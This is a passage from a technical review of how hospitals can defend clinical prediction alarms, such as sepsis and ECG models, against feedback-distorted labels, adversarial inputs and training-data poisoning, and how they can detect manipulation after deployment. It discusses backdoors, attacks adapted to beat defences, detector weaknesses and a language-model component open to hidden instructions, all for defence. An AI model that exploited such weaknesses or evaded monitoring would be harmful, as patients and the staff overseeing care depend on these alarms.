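Locking a model instead of retraining it may lower its performance only modestly. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a locked model with regularly retrained ones over six years of emergency department data. The locked model's average AUC was 0.875, against 0.893 for one retrained every six months. But a sudden change can make a locked model unusable. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that a hospital withdrew after the COVID-19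 pandemic changed its patient population. A compromise is to retrain only under a plan agreed in advance with the regulator.

Locking also does nothing for evaluation. In the worked example, a model that never changes would still have a measured sensitivity of 57%.

### Better labels and better records

Doctors can review charts to decide who really had sepsis, a process called adjudication. Wong and colleagues describe this manual review as the standard for judging automated labels. It could identify some sepsis patients whom staff wrongly dismissed, if the reviewers also look at patients who never received antibiotics.

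Review might also improve the timing of labels. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* asked 153 clinicians when they would start antibiotics in vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model trained to predict when patients meet that definition may warn doctors after they would already have acted.

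But adjudication can't fix the first loop. If early antibiotics prevented sepsis, even a perfect reviewer will find no sepsis in the chart. Seeing that an alert sounded may also influence reviewers, so a hospital would do better to hide it from them.

To correct for prevented cases, a developer has to know which alerts staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording this for every prediction, and warn that hospitals may otherwise be unable to measure a model's effect. Recording the reasons for overrides would also help. A developer should not treat "too busy" as a negative label in the same way as "examined the patient, no sign of infection", because being too busy is not evidence about the patient. However, staff in a hurry may pick whichever reason is quickest to select.

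Developers have tried using such records in several ways, and each has a drawback:

- They can tell the model which patients had an earlier alert that staff acted on. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, models came to rely too heavily on this information and did worse on new patients.
- They can remove flagged patients who did not have the outcome. Colacci and colleagues found that this may reduce the damage from retraining. In the worked example it would remove the 30 misleading labels, but also the 130 patients whose alerts really were false, from whom the model most needs to learn. The measured sensitivity would still be 57%.
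- They can remove every patient whom the model flagged. This worked best of the practical methods in Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, where false alerts were the problem. In the worked example it would leave only the 30 sepsis cases that the model had missed.

### Withholding some alerts

The most direct solution is to withhold alerts for a small, randomly chosen group of patients and see what happens to them. The model still scores them, but staff receive no alert that could change the outcome. If ten of the 100 patients heading for sepsis were in this group, the model would flag seven on average, giving the true sensitivity of 70%.

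But some of the patients without alerts would be worse off. To estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 80 sepsis cases in that group. The model would have flagged 56 of them, and at the rate in the example, treatment after an alert would have prevented sepsis in 24. Few ethics committees would allow 24 preventable cases of sepsis in order to measure sensitivity more accurately.

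The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the alert helps. Kamran and colleagues' results gave a hospital using the first version of Epic's model good reason to doubt that its alerts helped, and false alerts also cause harm, such as unnecessary antibiotic use. In that situation a randomised trial is easier to defend than continued use without evidence. But an alarm is difficult to turn off once staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the Epic model silently but could not, because the hospitals relied on them for patient care.

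In 2020, Adam and colleagues objected to randomness on practical grounds, because clinicians may stop trusting a model that gives two similar patients different results. Withholding alerts could have the same effect if staff noticed that an obviously sick patient had not triggered one.

The best time to collect clean data is therefore before launch, when a silent trial takes no existing protection away from patients. A hospital with several wards could also introduce the alarm one ward at a time, in random order, and compare those wards with the ones still waiting. Once the alarm is live, every record it affects is harder to interpret, and a hospital that didn't log its alerts and the responses to them can't reconstruct that log later.

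## Technical defences and what tests of them show

Developers and hospitals can defend a clinical alarm by protecting its data, changing the model or controlling what happens to its output. Most published defences worked in the tests reported with them, but many of those tests show little about how well the defence would work against a capable attacker.

### What a fair test assumes

An ordinary accuracy test samples cases and averages the results, which is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests would reveal the fault is

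1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, so a security test has to search for the worst one. The search may miss it, which means that any measured result is only an upper limit:

accuracy under the worst attack ≤ accuracy under any attack tried

A model can look robust if it is tested only against a weak attack. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, trained a network to outline thyroid nodules and measured how well its outlines overlapped with those of radiologists, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network scored 0.76 on unaltered images, 0.75 under a general-purpose attack, and 0.47 under an attack designed around the natural graininess of ultrasound. Both attacks could query the network 500 times.

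Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works, and to design attacks against that particular defence. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues describe success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as "an absolute bare-minimum".

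Past results support strict testing of defences. NIST (2025) reports that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and that another team defeated 13 defences by adapting its attack to each one. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a 2026 review, also concludes that many published defences fail when attackers adapt to them.

How well Dietrich and McShannon's own defences work depends heavily on the assumed attacker. They tried three ways of processing an image before or during analysis, such as blurring it slightly. The best raised the overlap score from 0.47 to 0.57 against the graininess attack, but none made a significant difference against an attack on the image's frequency components. On unaltered images, the defences lowered the score by about 0.003 or less. However, the altered images had been prepared against the undefended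 network, which they consider realistic because a hospital might add a defence without the attacker knowing. That may be true of some attackers, but the protection then depends on secrecy, so 0.57 is best read as a result under conditions that favour the defence. The test also covered only 31 nodules.

### Protecting the data

Authentication confirms who is sending or requesting data. COMPOSER, a sepsis model in use at UC San Diego Health, collects each patient's data every hour over an authenticated connection, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. Such a connection controls which software can read the record but doesn't show that the values in it are correct.

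A cryptographic hash is one way to make the digital fingerprint that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed storing for each image. It is a short code calculated from the file, and changing a single pixel produces a different one. If H is the hash function, a hospital can store H(x) when it captures a scan and later accept the scan only if

H(scan received) = H(scan captured)

Checking a file against a stored digital fingerprint takes almost no time and does not reduce the model's accuracy. It could reveal that someone had altered a CT scan in the archive, provided that person could not also replace the stored fingerprint. Harmless steps such as compressing or resizing an image also change the fingerprint, so the hospital needs a new one for each approved version. The check cannot detect a sensor on the wrong person's finger, because the data were already false when the device captured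 them.

Provenance records list where each piece of data came from and who changed it. They are most useful for training data, because a developer who suspects one source can remove its data and retrain the model. NIST calls poisoning aimed at particular patients notoriously hard to defend against, and recommends provenance records and access controls to counter it.

Developers can also screen training data for records that look unusual. According to NIST, this works better when poisoned records make up a fairly large share of the data than when they are few and well disguised. One early method leaves out any record that lowers the model's accuracy when added. It would probably have caught few of the poisoned records in the mortality models described earlier, because their backdoors barely affected accuracy on ordinary data.

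Some defences against poisoning guarantee that a prediction will not change if the number of false records added to the training data stays below a certain limit. They split the training records into separate groups, train a model on each group and take a majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models predict that a patient will die and 30 predict survival. Each false record reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. A tie would take 20 changed votes, so 19 false records cannot alter the result.

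However, each model learns from much less data. With 20,000 patients, each of the 100 models would train on 200, including about 27 who died, at the death rate in the mortality study. The guarantee is also modest, because even a unanimous vote would be secure against only 49 added records, while the most efficient mortality backdoor altered fewer than 100.

### Screening live readings

An anomaly detector checks each new reading before it reaches the clinical model. The team that had falsified glucose readings in 2024 later tested such detectors in *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), using predictions of glucose, death in intensive care and sepsis. They trained the detectors on patients whose readings had changed least under a simulated attack, and added some altered examples. These detectors caught 71% to 72% of altered inputs, averaged over three datasets, four attacks and five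 detectors. Conventionally trained detectors had caught 65% for the patients most exposed to attack.

The improved screen still missed more than a quarter of the altered examples. In one set of tests, almost 100% of one detector's flags were correct, compared with 54% of another's. The new training method lowered the share of correct flags for a third detector from 60% to 39%. The team had set the detectors for training data in which half the examples were altered. In a hospital almost every reading is genuine, so the share of correct flags could be much lower.

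Two choices made the test easier for the detectors. The simulated attacker did not know the detectors existed, as Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge. In the intensive care data, the altered pacemaker rates ranged from 150 to 200 beats a minute, while the highest genuine rate was 130, so a simple upper limit would have caught every altered rate.

Real illness also produces abnormal readings. When the team applied a standard statistical test to genuine records in the sepsis dataset, the test classed about 5% of the average patient's measurements as outliers, but 37% of one patient's. A screen that rejects unusual readings may therefore reject them most often for the patients who most need an alarm.

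### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training shows a model altered inputs with their correct labels while it learns. Its objective is

min over θ of the average, over all training cases (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f_θ for the model and y for the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, and the two alternate throughout training. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

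The label y stays the same whatever δ is, so the method assumes that no change smaller than ε alters the patient's real condition. If ε is too large, a model could learn to treat normal and dangerous lactate levels alike. Pias and colleagues warned about this conflict between robustness and responsiveness.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defences on a public ECG collection, using the kind of smooth alteration that Han and colleagues introduced. The F1 scores in the table combine sensitivity with positive predictive value, and a perfect model scores 1.

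| Defence | Unaltered ECGs | Altered ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Noise removal | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| Jia and Liao's method, which focuses on the shape of the heartbeat | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |

With noise removal, the model performed worse under attack than with no defence, probably because the attack's smooth alterations don't look like noise. Adversarial training worked best and barely reduced performance on ordinary ECGs, but it had an advantage because the test used the same type of attack as the training. The paper is short and gives few details of the attack, so the ranking of the defences is more informative than the exact scores.

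In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang report a much larger loss of accuracy after applying adversarial training to groups of networks. Accuracy on unaltered 12-lead ECGs, with nine possible diagnoses, fell from 80.3% to 58.4%. On single-lead ECGs, it fell only from 83.8% to 83.4%. They suspect that the networks were too small to learn both the diagnoses and the resistance to attack. Network size cannot fully explain results on 12-lead ECGs in general, since Jia and Liao's collection also has 12 leads. The strength of the attacks used in training may also matter. A developer can't assume that the loss measured on one dataset will be the same on another.

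### Networks that fail differently

An ensemble combines several models trained for the same task, usually by averaging their outputs. Disagreement among the models is a sign of uncertainty. But an alteration made for one network often works on others trained in the same way, so it can cause errors in all of them at once.

Wiedeman and Wang tried to prevent this in two ways. To decorrelate the networks, they added a penalty during training whenever one network's internal features were predictable from another's. This added about ten minutes to six hours of training per network. They also gave the networks different frequency bands of the ECG. The attacker in their tests had full knowledge of every network in the ensemble, which made these tests harder than the ones for glucose and ultrasound.

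The table gives their results for 12-lead ECGs under the weakest smooth attack they tried. The last column is an average over every possible cutoff for calling an answer uncertain.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Wrong answers marked uncertain, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80.3% | 29.1% | 26.6% |
| Decorrelated, with separate frequencies | 80.3% | 24.4% | 60.9% |
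| Adversarially trained | 58.4% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

The decorrelated ensemble was no better at diagnosing altered ECGs. It was slightly worse, and under the strongest attacks its accuracy was zero. What improved was its ability to mark wrong answers as doubtful, so that software could send them to a person. (The figures for the adversarially trained ensemble need some caution, because the paper prints identical values for two different types of attack, which looks like a copying error.)

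It also has a drawback that its ordinary accuracy of 80.3% does not reflect. On unaltered ECGs, the share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain fell from 77.9% to 71.5%. In a hospital, that would mean more reviews of ECGs it had read correctly or more errors that nobody reviews.

Wiedeman and Wang then simulated a clinic in which half the ECGs had been altered to varying degrees and clinicians read those with the least certain ensemble predictions. They assumed that enough clinicians were available and that every clinician's reading was correct. Under these assumptions, the decorrelated ensemble left the fewest errors on the 12-lead data.

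The same idea can be applied to whole products. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with those of its earlier versions and of other suppliers' models, and investigating systematic disagreements. They describe every version of this proposal as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost.

### Certified robustness

All the results described so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Certified robustness methods avoid this by proving mathematically that no change to the input within a stated size can alter the output.

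The proof is short for a linear score, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w · x + b

A change δ moves the score by w · δ, which can never exceed ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. The score therefore cannot cross the cutoff t as long as the change is smaller than

r = |s(x) − t| / ‖w‖

This guaranteed radius is the score's distance from the cutoff divided by the size of the weights. Suppose a score uses heart rate with a weight of 3 and lactate with a weight of 4, both measured in standard deviations. The size of the weights is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the patient's score is 2 above the cutoff, the radius is 2/5 = 0.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of lactate is 2 mmol/L and the heart rate is correct, no false lactate result within 0.8 mmol/L of the true one could cancel the alert.

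Neural networks have no formula this simple. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins clearly enough, a small change to the input can't overturn it. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names long computing time as the main weakness, because using fewer noisy copies to save time means either more false guarantees or more robust inputs left without one. This is a serious drawback for an alarm that must respond within seconds. NIST adds that smoothing reduces accuracy and typically certifies only some of the inputs. The smoothing result in Jia and Liao's table is a measured score under one attack, so it does not show how many of their ECGs had a guarantee.

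Clinical records suit these methods badly for several reasons:

- Attackers can replace whole values. A guarantee that covers an error of 0.8 mmol/L does not help when the false result is off by 4.
- A single radius has to cover measurements with different units and different clinical importance. Half a standard deviation may be harmless for one and dangerous for another.
- Adding a little random noise to a diagnosis code produces a value that means nothing.
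- Gaps complicate the arithmetic. If software copies one lactate result into six hourly cells, a single false result moves the record √6, or about 2.4, times as far as a change to one cell.
- The usual distance compares two records moment by moment. If a nurse enters the same readings an hour late, the distance may be large although the patient's condition is the same.

Researchers have begun to work on the last problem. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies anomaly detection using dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two series after stretching or shifting one to line up with the other.

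Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model scores a sick patient far below the alarm cutoff, the certified radius is large, so the certificate guarantees that even fairly large changes to the input would leave the case missed.

### Declining to score

Abstention is useful when a model is likely to be wrong. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, built it into COMPOSER. The model keeps two sets of past examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each new hour of data it calculates, separately for each set,

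p = (stored examples at least as unusual as the new one) / (all stored examples in the set)

If p is 0.05 or less for both sets, the new data resemble neither group and COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a score.

The team tested COMPOSER on emergency and intensive care patients from two American hospital systems. In intensive care at the hospital that had supplied no training data, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network that always gave a score. COMPOSER also treats old measurements differently, so abstention may not explain the whole difference. The reported positive predictive values, 24.3% and 23.0%, are hard to reconcile with such a large drop, because the share of correct alerts should rise much further if six in seven false alarms disappear and most true ones remain.

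Abstention leaves some patient-hours unscored. COMPOSER rejected between 14% and 25% of all patient-hours, depending on the unit. It rejected fewer of the hours leading up to sepsis: 12% to 14% in intensive care and 7% to 10% in emergency departments. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had all of those hours rejected.

A hospital should count unscored hours when it reports sensitivity. If a model scores 87% of septic hours and flags 80% of those, it flags

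0.87 × 80% ≈ 70%

of all septic hours. "Indeterminate" also must not look like "low risk" on the screen. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is unclear what staff should do with such a result. They suggest further blood tests in some cases, and recommend running the model alongside normal care. The rate of indeterminate results could also help a hospital notice when its patients or data have changed.

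*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that COMPOSER's introduction in two emergency departments was associated with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. The figure comes from a quality improvement project and reflects the whole programme, including how staff responded. Neither this project nor the 2021 tests provide evidence about attacks. The 2021 tests used unfamiliar patients and incomplete data, but no one was trying to mislead the model. Abstention should catch some crude tampering, as it catches typing errors, but a plausible false value may be too similar to familiar data to trigger it.

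A later version sends cases with uncertain scores to a language model, which evaluates 19 possible diagnoses. This may give staff more to act on, but it adds a component that could be vulnerable to hidden instructions in its input text.

### Sensors that check each other

Software can compare the heart rate from the ECG with the rate from the finger sensor and treat a large difference as a warning:

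|heart rate from ECG − heart rate from pulse| > d

where d is the largest difference that staff would accept. If each sensor gave a false rate in 1% of readings, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong together in only 0.01%.

That calculation fails when both signals pass through one monitor that an intruder controls. The sensors need separate paths to the software as well as separate places on the body. According to NIST, some papers on models that combine several types of input found that the combination gives a degree of protection, while others found that such models were vulnerable when an attacker altered all the inputs together.

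When the sensors disagree, neither should be able to overrule the other. The 2015 alarm filter let the pulse signal do this. Sounding the alarm and asking someone to check both sensors is safer, but it causes extra alarms because patients move and finger sensors slip.

### An alarm the model cannot silence

The learned filters described earlier sound only when the monitor's ordinary rule is met and the model agrees. A hospital can add a simple fallback, e(x), which equals 1 when a measurement passes an extreme limit. The alarm then sounds when

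e(x) = 1, or when r(x) = 1 and s(x) ≥ t

With this rule, no output from the model can stop an alarm for an extreme reading. The fallback can also catch cases the model misses even when no one is attacking it. In Pias and colleagues' tests, for example, one model missed patients with severe hypothermia, and a fixed limit at 34 °C would have sounded an alarm for all of them.

Letting every alarm that crosses an extreme limit sound increases the alarm burden, because alarms based on one measurement don't take the patient's other signals into account and are often false. In the earlier example, a filter suppressed 56 of 70 false alarms. If ten of those had crossed the extreme limit, staff would hear them again, but the filter would still remove 46. A hospital can measure this trade-off on its own past alarms before choosing the limits.

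The fallback rule should run on the bedside monitor so it keeps working if the network or the model's server fails. It gives no protection when the monitor itself produces false readings, so it works best with a second sensor on a separate path. Researchers do not appear to have tested this arrangement against an attacker, but its protection against a faulty or manipulated model follows from the rule itself and doesn't depend on predicting how the model will fail.

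## Detecting manipulation after deployment

A fallback alarm limits the harm from a manipulated model, but it doesn't reveal the manipulation. To detect it, a hospital has to compare the model's current behavior with its past behavior. Comparing the model's alarms with confirmed outcomes is the most informative check, but also the slowest.

### What a hospital can watch

| What to watch | When the hospital knows it | What it can miss |
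|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including gaps | Minutes to hours | False values that look ordinary |
| Scores | As soon as the model runs | Changes that raise some scores and lower others |
| Alert rate | A day to a week | A loss of true alerts, which are a minority of all alerts |
| Overrides | Hours, if staff record them | Patients for whom no alert sounded |
| Confirmed outcomes | Days to months | Harm to one patient or a small group |

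Counting alerts takes little effort, but it detects a flood of false alerts much better than a loss of sensitivity. At a hospital with ten sepsis cases among 200 patients a week, the sepsis model from the first section normally produces about 27 alerts a week, and chance alone moves that count by about five either way. A flood of false alerts that raised the count to 37 would stand out within two or three weeks. The fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% would still go unnoticed, because it removes only about two alerts a week.

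Alert rates also change without tampering. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the cutoff, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A weekend with many admissions would therefore raise the alert rate even if the model had not changed. That model's normal sensitivity was 62%, so a figure near 60% is not in itself a sign of tampering, and each hospital needs its own baseline for comparison.

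Outcomes take longer to observe, and treatment that follows an alert can distort them. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest tracking an earlier outcome as a substitute. For a model that predicts survival to 30 days, a hospital could track how well it predicts survival to five days. The substitute doesn't have to meet the standard for substitute outcomes in drug trials, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

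The FDA's draft guidance recommends monitoring AI health tools after launch, but only 9% of FDA-registered tools had a plan to do so, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### Control charts

A control chart plots a number over time against limits that mark its normal range. Factories have long used such charts to distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in a process. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, tests each point separately, so it detects large sudden changes and isolated outliers. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until their total is too large to attribute to chance.

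Suppose a hospital adds 0.7 to a running total whenever the model misses a confirmed sepsis case, subtracts 0.3 whenever it flags one, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + wₙ), where wₙ = 0.7 for a missed case and −0.3 for a flagged one

Suppose a running total rises by 0.7 for each event the system misses and falls by 0.3 for each event it detects. At 80% sensitivity, the average change per event is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.10, so the total drifts back towards zero. At 60%, it is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.10, so the total climbs until it crosses the limit that signals a drop in sensitivity. A higher limit gives fewer false signals but detects a real drop later.

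Feng and colleagues simulated a model that predicts low blood pressure and changed the relationship between its inputs and the outcome at the 30th patient. Their monitoring chart crossed its limit only five patients later, but they had deliberately made the change large. They also noted that very few studies had tested continuous monitoring on medical data, and that most of those used simulations or one private dataset.

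The choice of metric matters as much as the type of chart. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a system for monitoring and updating medical models and tried it on public sepsis data. In one test they added 25,000 badly corrupted records to a training set of about 24,000. The retrained model's sensitivity fell from 82% to 43%, while its AUC barely moved, from 0.919 to 0.912. As in the feedback simulations described earlier, the AUC did not reveal the damage. The corruption was far cruder than a careful attacker's would be, but the AUC can miss a fall in sensitivity however the data are corrupted.

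### Tests for distribution shift

A shift test asks whether recent data could plausibly come from the same source as older data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. For every value v, it compares the share of old readings at or below v with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap:

D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of last year's lactate results were at or below 1.5 mmol/L and 65% of this month's are, D is at least 0.15. Whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how many results there are in each period.

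If 34 independent measurements are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁴, or about 83%. Afdideh and colleagues monitored 34 measurements and corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence from each. They checked whether the test could distinguish patients at two different hospitals. At their preset threshold, it never raised a false alarm, but it detected none of the differences in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200 and all of them in batches of 500. The hospital in the example would need two and a half weeks to collect data on 500 patients.

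A lower threshold would have worked sooner, since the scores for the two hospitals were already completely separate at 100 patients. But two hospitals probably differ more than one hospital does from month to month. Testing each measurement separately also misses changes in how measurements relate. Someone could swap carbon dioxide results between patients and leave the overall distribution unchanged, even though many records would no longer fit the acidity equation.

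A significant shift need not be harmful. Dolin and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as two separate tests. One asks whether the data have changed. The other asks whether performance M has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

M_before − M_after > τ

Two studies suggest that a change in a model's data does not always mean its performance has worsened. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a blood-culture model over 3,035 emergency visits. The share of patients admitted to hospital drifted outside its control limits, but the model's performance stayed within its own. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) concluded that input shifts were useful as an early warning but did not reliably predict harmful errors.

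### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to find

The second test needs confirmed cases. Let p₀ be the normal sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of cases is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

An 80% baseline is realistic. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the cutoff for the COMPOSER sepsis model was set to reach that figure.

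| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | Time at ten cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 70% | 109 | 11 weeks |
| 75% | 419 | 42 weeks |

In the first row, the hospital investigates if the model misses ten or more of 29 cases. The model would normally miss about six, and about twelve after its sensitivity falls. So by the time the hospital notices, the model has failed to flag roughly six more patients than usual, and the hospital also needs time to confirm the diagnoses.

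A hospital that repeated this test every three weeks would run it 17 times a year and have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. A CUSUM chart is better suited to continuous checking if the hospital sets its limit to account for repeated use.

A fall in sensitivity takes much longer to detect when it affects only a small group of patients. In the earlier example, poisoning halved sensitivity for 5% of sepsis patients. Even if the hospital tracked that group separately, it would take 16 weeks to collect the eight or so cases needed to show the fall.

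### Interference with one patient

Charts of averages will not reveal an attack on a single patient, because one extra miss among 29 cases lowers measured sensitivity by about three percentage points, which is well within chance variation. Outlier tests help if the false value is extreme, but a competent attacker would choose a plausible one.

To detect manipulation in individual cases, a hospital can automatically compare each result in the record with the copy stored by the laboratory analyser or monitor, and investigate any mismatch. It can also review every confirmed sepsis case that the model missed. With ten confirmed cases a week and 80% sensitivity, that means reviewing about two charts a week. The reviewer should check whether the data that reached the model were genuine, as well as whether the score was reasonable.

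### Attack, update or different patients

If the average lactate result reaching a sepsis model drops by a tenth in one week, a chart of that average cannot show whether someone altered the results. The same drop could appear because the laboratory recalibrated an analyser, a software update changed how results reach the model, or the hospital admitted healthier patients.

Software updates are common enough to suspect early. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Patient populations can also change abruptly. Feng and colleagues describe a hospital admission model whose accuracy dropped when COVID-19 changed patients' breathing rates and how they arrived.

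They recommend drawing a cause-and-effect diagram, with the drop in performance at its head and possible causes on branches, and grouping inputs that come from the same device. The pattern of the change then narrows the search:

| Possible cause | Pattern that points to it | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Many measurements shift, along with age or diagnosis | Admissions |
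| New equipment or test method | Only measurements from one device or laboratory shift | Maintenance and calibration logs |
| Software update | The change starts at one moment wherever that version runs | Version history of the model, cutoff and data connections |
| New clinical policy | Orders and treatments change more than measurements do | Protocols and order logs |
| Interference | Copies of the same data disagree | Device logs, access logs and stored fingerprints |

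Investigators can rely mainly on two comparisons. First, the hospital can run the stored inputs through an archived copy of the model. If the new score differs from the logged one, the model or the software around it has changed. If the scores agree, the investigator can compare copies of the inputs from the record back through the network to the device, and look for the first place where two copies differ. That locates the alteration, although a faulty conversion between systems could have caused it as easily as an intruder.

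Both comparisons require logs that the hospital was already keeping before the incident, stored on a system that an intruder in the patient record cannot change. They fail if the device itself recorded false data, for example because a sensor was on the wrong person's finger. Access logs show which login made a change, but on a ward with shared computers the login may not identify the person. An update can itself be the attack, so investigators should compare the installed file with the manufacturer's original. 24x7 reports advice that equipment teams also review the manufacturer's software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

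### How problems surface today

Most public evidence about failing AI devices comes from reports of individual events. In the United States these go into an FDA database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports in MAUDE for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them.

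These two products were not necessarily the most dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use a device, and a conscientious manufacturer may simply report more. Both deaths in the sample came with an explanation that the device was not responsible. A platform that shows patients' heart signals and alarms remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

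Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, so an investigator looking for an attack could not match those events to an update or an intrusion. More fundamentally, the form describes single events. A model that gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease is clearly wrong if only 30 of them have it, but no individual report would show the error, because any one patient with an 80% risk may turn out not to have the disease.

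Other counts differ because researchers search the database in different ways. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, 458 of them about malfunctions, for 36 devices. Searching is difficult partly because device naming systems have no codes for AI, and *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes screening entries by hand for this reason. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to add fields for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and its patients.

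Recalls are a second source of evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the 182 events, and 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies and devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

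Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Problems with how people used the device were among the factors most strongly associated with recall, but the estimate is very uncertain because so few devices were recalled. Of the devices with a published clinical study, 2.6% were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without a published study.

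These studies offer little information about manipulation. Lee and colleagues sorted causes into five categories, none of which was tampering. A manufacturer that found wrong outputs but didn't suspect interference would presumably file them as measurement errors.

### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, has run a confidential reporting network since 1972 and extended it in 2026 to errors by AI tools. Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. The network could fill some of the gaps in MAUDE, because hospitals can report near misses and suspicious outputs that never led to adverse events.

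The network still depends on someone noticing a problem. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety and risk, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 34% had not. The other 35% were unsure, which is more worrying because a hospital would expect these people to know.

In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced an FDA contract to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was seeking hospitals to take part and gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) confirmed the contract on December 3. The FDA had earlier asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. According to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), participating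 hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will display the results.

The project's pooled data could help to identify attacks by allowing comparisons that a single hospital cannot make, although nobody designed the project for that purpose. If a product deteriorates at every hospital on the day of an update, the update is the first thing to suspect. If it deteriorates at one hospital but the same version runs normally elsewhere, the cause is probably local.

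### Who may override, suspend and restore

Before a hospital switches an alarm on, it needs to decide who may override a single output, who may suspend the system across a unit, and who may declare it safe to use again. The bedside clinician has to be able to override an output immediately. Someone with the authority to suspend the system also has to be on duty at night, because a committee that meets monthly can't respond to an intrusion in time.

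People who can judge both the data and the clinical risk should decide whether to restore the system. Feng and colleagues propose a permanent hospital team of clinicians, statisticians and IT staff for this. The manufacturer has data from many hospitals, which helps diagnose problems with the system, but it has a conflict of interest when it judges its own product.

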